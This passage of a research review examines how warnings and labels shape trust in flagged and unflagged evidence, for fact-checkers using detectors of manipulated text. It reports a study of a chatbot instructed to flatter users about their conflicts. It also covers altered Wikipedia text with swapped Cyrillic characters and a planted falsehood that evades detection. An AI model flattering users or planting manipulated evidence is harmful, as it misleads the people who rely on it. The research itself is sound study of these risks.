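The researchers then tested whether warnings led people to seek another source by informing them or by frightening them. After each warning, participants answered questions that measured how well they had understood it and how much harm they expected from the website, both scored from −2 to 2. Among liberal participants, the design that said only "WARNING: This website is dangerous" scored −1.94 for understanding, and the most informative design scored 1.41. These participants sought another source 85% of the time with the first and 87% with the second. Fear made no clear difference either. The same bare warning was the most frightening design, scoring 1.18 for expected harm,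 and the least frightening scored −0.76. Participants sought another source 85% of the time with the most frightening design and 82% with the least. Neither comparison showed a significant difference among conservatives.

Kaiser and colleagues suspect that people changed their behavior mainly because the warning was in their way, but they didn't test this directly. Liberal participants encountered the most informative design only 39 times and the least frightening one only 17 times, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect of understanding or fear.

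The experiment also couldn't show whether people were right to leave the flagged page, because the warning appeared on whichever relevant result a participant clicked first, and all the results were screenshots of real news articles. Participants lost almost nothing by leaving, since two other results contained the same answer without a warning. But a fact-checker may have only one page that states the decisive fact. In that case, it would make more sense for the system to let the reviewer open the flagged page freely, but require a comparison with a second source before accepting a verdict based on it.

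### Less trust but the same influence

A warning can also lower people's opinion of a source without changing what they do with its advice. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested this in an experiment whose analysis plan they had published in advance. The 2,610 participants discussed a real conflict in their lives with a chatbot instructed to treat their behaviour as justified.

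One group saw no label, and the others saw one of three banners above the whole conversation. The mildest banner said only that the chatbot was AI. A stronger one also warned that the chatbot might agree with users even when they were wrong, and the strongest added a mention of harm to relationships and well-being.

The table gives the effects of the two stronger banners as Cohen's d, the difference from the unlabelled group divided by the standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect.

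| Outcome | Warning about flattery | Warning about flattery and its harms |
|---|---|---|
| Moral trust in the chatbot | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Perceived objectivity | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of using it again | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Belief that one was in the right | −0.08, not significant | −0.09, not significant |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | +0.06, not significant | −0.01, not significant |

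The mildest banner had no detectable effect on any outcome. The stronger banners made people trust the chatbot slightly less, but did not reliably make them less sure they were in the right or more willing to repair the conflict.

The contrast is less sharp than the title suggests. The effects on perceived objectivity and on people's belief that they were in the right are almost the same size, although only the first is statistically significant. The researchers had decided in advance that an effect of 0.15 would matter. The 95% confidence intervals for the second effect extend to −0.19 and −0.20, so the experiment shows that any improvement was small but doesn't rule out one of 0.15.

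Discussing one's own behaviour is very different from checking evidence, and flattery may work through feelings that a fact-checker has no reason to have about a web page. The result is still a reason to measure reviewers' verdicts as well as their trust. Reviewers who see a permanent banner saying "this system can be misled by altered text" might rate the system lower but continue to accept its conclusions.

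### Honest texts that a system flags by mistake

*Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2023) provides the clearest measurement of how wrong warnings affect trust in true information. Its 2,159 American participants saw 40 political headlines, half of them true. Some also saw a verdict from ChatGPT 3.5 below each headline.

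This early model labeled 18 of the 20 false headlines as false and the other two as unsure. It did much worse on the true headlines, labeling only three as true, four as false and 13 as unsure.

DeVerna and colleagues found that, overall, ChatGPT's verdicts on headlines did not make people significantly better at telling true from false. Fact checks by humans did, widening the gap between belief in true and false headlines by 18.06 percentage points, mostly because people believed more of the true ones. Belief in false headlines did not fall significantly when ChatGPT judged them correctly. When ChatGPT wrongly labeled a true headline false, the share of people who believed it was 12.75 points lower than in a group that saw no verdicts. When its verdict on a false headline was uncertain, belief in the headline was 9.12 points higher than in that group.

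The harmful effects were measured on four true headlines and two false ones, so their exact size is uncertain. A current model would make different and probably fewer mistakes, but readers would find it just as hard to tell its wrong verdicts from its right ones.

Attackers could exploit warnings by deliberately raising false alarms about honest evidence to make people distrust it. Höltervennhoff and colleagues cite work by Hameleers and Marquart in which maliciously assigned misinformation labels reduced the credibility of authentic content. They also cite Hoes and colleagues, who found that three measures against misinformation made people more suspicious of authentic information.

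### Labels that people mistake for verdicts

A correct label can reduce belief in a true statement if readers misunderstand what the label means. Labels for AI-generated content are a good test of this because they describe the content's origin, not its accuracy. A warning about altered characters also doesn't indicate whether the text is accurate.

*That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2026) tested labels for AI-generated images on 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union in April 2025. Each participant judged the claims in 24 social media posts, six for each combination of a true or false claim with a photograph or an AI-generated image. One group saw no labels, another saw a correct label on every AI-generated image, and a third saw labels that were wrong for a third of the images.

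The next table compares the unlabelled group with the other two combined. Höltervennhoff and colleagues state the percentages in the first row. The other percentages are approximate because they are calculated from the rounded coefficients of the researchers' statistical model.

| Post | Correct judgments without labels | Correct judgments with labels |
|---|---|---|
| False claim, AI-generated image | 82.1% | 84.9% |
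| True claim, AI-generated image | about 45% | about 40% |
| False claim, photograph | about 72% | about 68% |
| True claim, photograph | no significant difference | no significant difference |

With the labels, people believed fewer false claims that came with AI-generated images, but they also believed fewer true claims with such images and more false claims with ordinary photographs. They seem to have taken a label as a sign that the claim was false and a missing label as a sign that it was true. Overall, they were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones with labels, and their d′, a measure that is 0 when people can't tell the two apart, fell from 0.47 to 0.41.

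People relied on the labels even when a third of them were wrong. When an AI-generated image lacked its label, they were more likely to believe the post, whether its claim was true or false. Wrong labels on photographs had no significant effect, but each participant saw only four of them.

People can rely on labels while doubting their accuracy, even when every label is correct. In the group that saw only correct labels, 67.3% thought they had seen unlabelled AI-generated images, and 48.9% thought some photographs had been labelled by mistake.

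Results for text are less consistent. An experiment by Altay and Gilardi, which Höltervennhoff and colleagues discuss, found that AI labels lowered trust in headlines even when the headlines were true or written by people. A similar study by Li and Yang found no significant effect on perceived accuracy. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) suggests that volunteer samples may explain some of the disagreement. In its more representative sample of British adults, the label lowered the perceived accuracy of an article but had limited other effects.

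### Texts without a warning

If a system attaches warnings to some false headlines, people may assume that it has checked the others and found them accurate. Pennycook and colleagues named this the "implied truth effect". In their first experiment, false headlines without a warning had an average rating of 0.229 when other headlines carried warnings and 0.220 when none did.

The effect was larger in the experiment on sharing. One group saw the "FALSE" stamp on three quarters of the false headlines. Another group saw those stamps and also a "TRUE" stamp on three quarters of the true headlines. The table shows the percentage of headlines that people would consider sharing.

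| Headline | No stamps in the experiment | Only "FALSE" stamps | "FALSE" and "TRUE" stamps |
|---|---|---|---|
| False, stamped | – | 16.1% | 13.7% |
| False, not stamped | 29.8% | 36.2% | 26.9% |
| True, not stamped | 40.9% | 44.5% | 35.2% |
| True, stamped | – | – | 46.0% |

The "TRUE" stamps removed the effect, apparently because people could now see which headlines someone had checked. The share of participants who thought the unstamped headlines had passed a check was 38.3% with only "FALSE" stamps and 16.0% with both stamps. But people also became less willing to share true headlines that nobody had checked.

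When only "FALSE" stamps appeared, 16 of the 20 unstamped headlines were true, compared with half of all the headlines. Trusting the unstamped headlines more was therefore reasonable on average, but it also meant trusting the four false ones more.

Whether warnings do more good than harm therefore depends on how many false items they reach. Let W be the fall in belief when a false item carries a warning, I the rise when it doesn't, and t the share of false items that carry one. Average belief in false items falls only if

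t > I / (I + W).

In the sharing experiment, W was 13.7 points and I was 6.4, so the limit is about 32%. The ratings in the first experiment give about 21%. Pennycook and colleagues estimate that warnings backfire overall if they reach fewer than a third of false headlines, though they add that the effect may be weaker if people know most headlines go unchecked. For comparison, RAGDefender caught only about a third of the planted falsehoods it was not designed for.

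A brief search turned up no direct replication. The image-label study found a similar rise in belief in unlabeled false claims, but Altay and Gilardi found no such effect for headlines. The size of the effect for written evidence is therefore uncertain.

Readers could make the same inference within a single document. *Iffy-Or-Not* (2025) describes a tool that highlights weak arguments on web pages, and one user worried that people might assume the unhighlighted parts were fine. Marking suspicious words carries the same risk. The tool's designers consider having people read the text before seeing the highlights, but caution that first impressions are hard to correct.

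### Four documents

Suppose a fact-checker is investigating the claim that Murda Beatz's real name is Marshall Mathers. A search returns four documents, and the fact-checker starts out 60% confident in what each one states. A detector flags two of them.

This example assumes that a warning lowers confidence by 12 points and that the absence of one raises it by 4. Both numbers are invented, but the first is close to what DeVerna and colleagues measured for wrongly flagged headlines, and Pennycook and colleagues found that the absence of a warning had roughly a third as large an effect as a warning.

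| Document | Detector | Name it gives | Confidence | Change in the right direction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia sentence with a Cyrillic о in the surname | flags it correctly | Lindstrom (true) | 60% → 48% | no |
| Copy of the sentence, rewritten to support the claim | misses it | Mathers (false) | 60% → 64% | no |
| Untouched newspaper article with a rare name | flags it by mistake | Lindstrom (true) | 60% → 48% | no |
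| Untouched interview | correctly leaves it alone | Lindstrom (true) | 60% → 64% | yes |

The detector is right about two of the documents, but the fact-checker's confidence moves in the right direction for only one. The fact-checker now has an average confidence of 53% in the three true documents and 64% in the false one.

Each error needs a different remedy. For the Wikipedia sentence, showing the restored surname is enough, because the visible wording has not changed. For the newspaper article, marking the suspicious words would show the fact-checker that the detector reacted to the name, which the interview confirms.

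The rewritten copy is the hardest case because the detector has found nothing to display. The system can at least list the checks it ran, for example "characters checked, wording not compared with an earlier version". It could also mark pages that match an archived copy, like the "TRUE" stamps. But genuine pages that were never archived might then lose credibility, as the unchecked true headlines did.

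How much confidence an absent warning deserves depends on the detector. By Bayes' rule, the chance that an unflagged text is manipulated is

b(1 − t) / (b(1 − t) + (1 − b)(1 − f)),

where b is the base rate, t is now the detector's true positive rate and f its false positive rate. Suppose 1% of texts are manipulated and the detector wrongly flags 10% of clean ones. If it catches 98% of manipulated texts, about one unflagged text in 4,500 is manipulated. If it catches 30%, the figure is about one in 130, hardly better than the one in 100 before any check. The same empty space on the screen can therefore be strong evidence against one kind of manipulation and almost none against another. In neither case is it evidence that the text is true.

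### Trained reviewers and casual readers

Unlike the participants in these studies, professional reviewers have to justify their decisions and can look things up. The participants who judged headlines saw only the headline and, in some groups, a verdict or label. A fact-checker who doubted a true headline would normally search for confirmation, so the fall of 12.75 points probably overstates the damage to a final verdict. A wrong warning could still waste time, or lead a reviewer with a full queue to use a different source.

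Fact-checkers plausibly overlook small warnings too. Braz and colleagues' code reviewers missed serious flaws because they were concentrating on something else, and a fact-checker absorbed in a claim could miss an icon in the same way. A warning that interrupts fact-checkers would probably have a smaller effect than it did in Kaiser and colleagues' experiment, because those participants rarely consulted a second source without a warning, whereas fact-checkers often do.

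Reviewers may also trust unflagged texts too much. If they believe that the system has checked everything, they can reasonably assume that an unflagged text hasn't been manipulated, and a heavy workload gives them good reason to concentrate on the flagged ones. Reviewers don't learn from their professional training what a particular detector can miss, so they would need to learn its detection rate for each kind of manipulation. A general explanation may not be enough, since the instructions in the sharing experiment explained that some unstamped headlines hadn't been checked, and many participants still thought these headlines had passed a check.

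Training should help more with people's tendency to confuse altered text with false text. A fact-checker can learn that a strange character is weak evidence of whether a sentence is true, and can compare the sentence with another source. Social media users usually have neither the training nor a reason to compare sources.

The results on sharing mainly concern casual readers. People share headlines partly to impress friends or show which group they belong to, and neither motive should affect a fact-checker's verdict. The chatbot's influence on personal conflicts is also a poor guide to professional review, since reviewers seldom judge their own behaviour. Peer reviewers come closer to doing so when an AI system praises a draft of their report.
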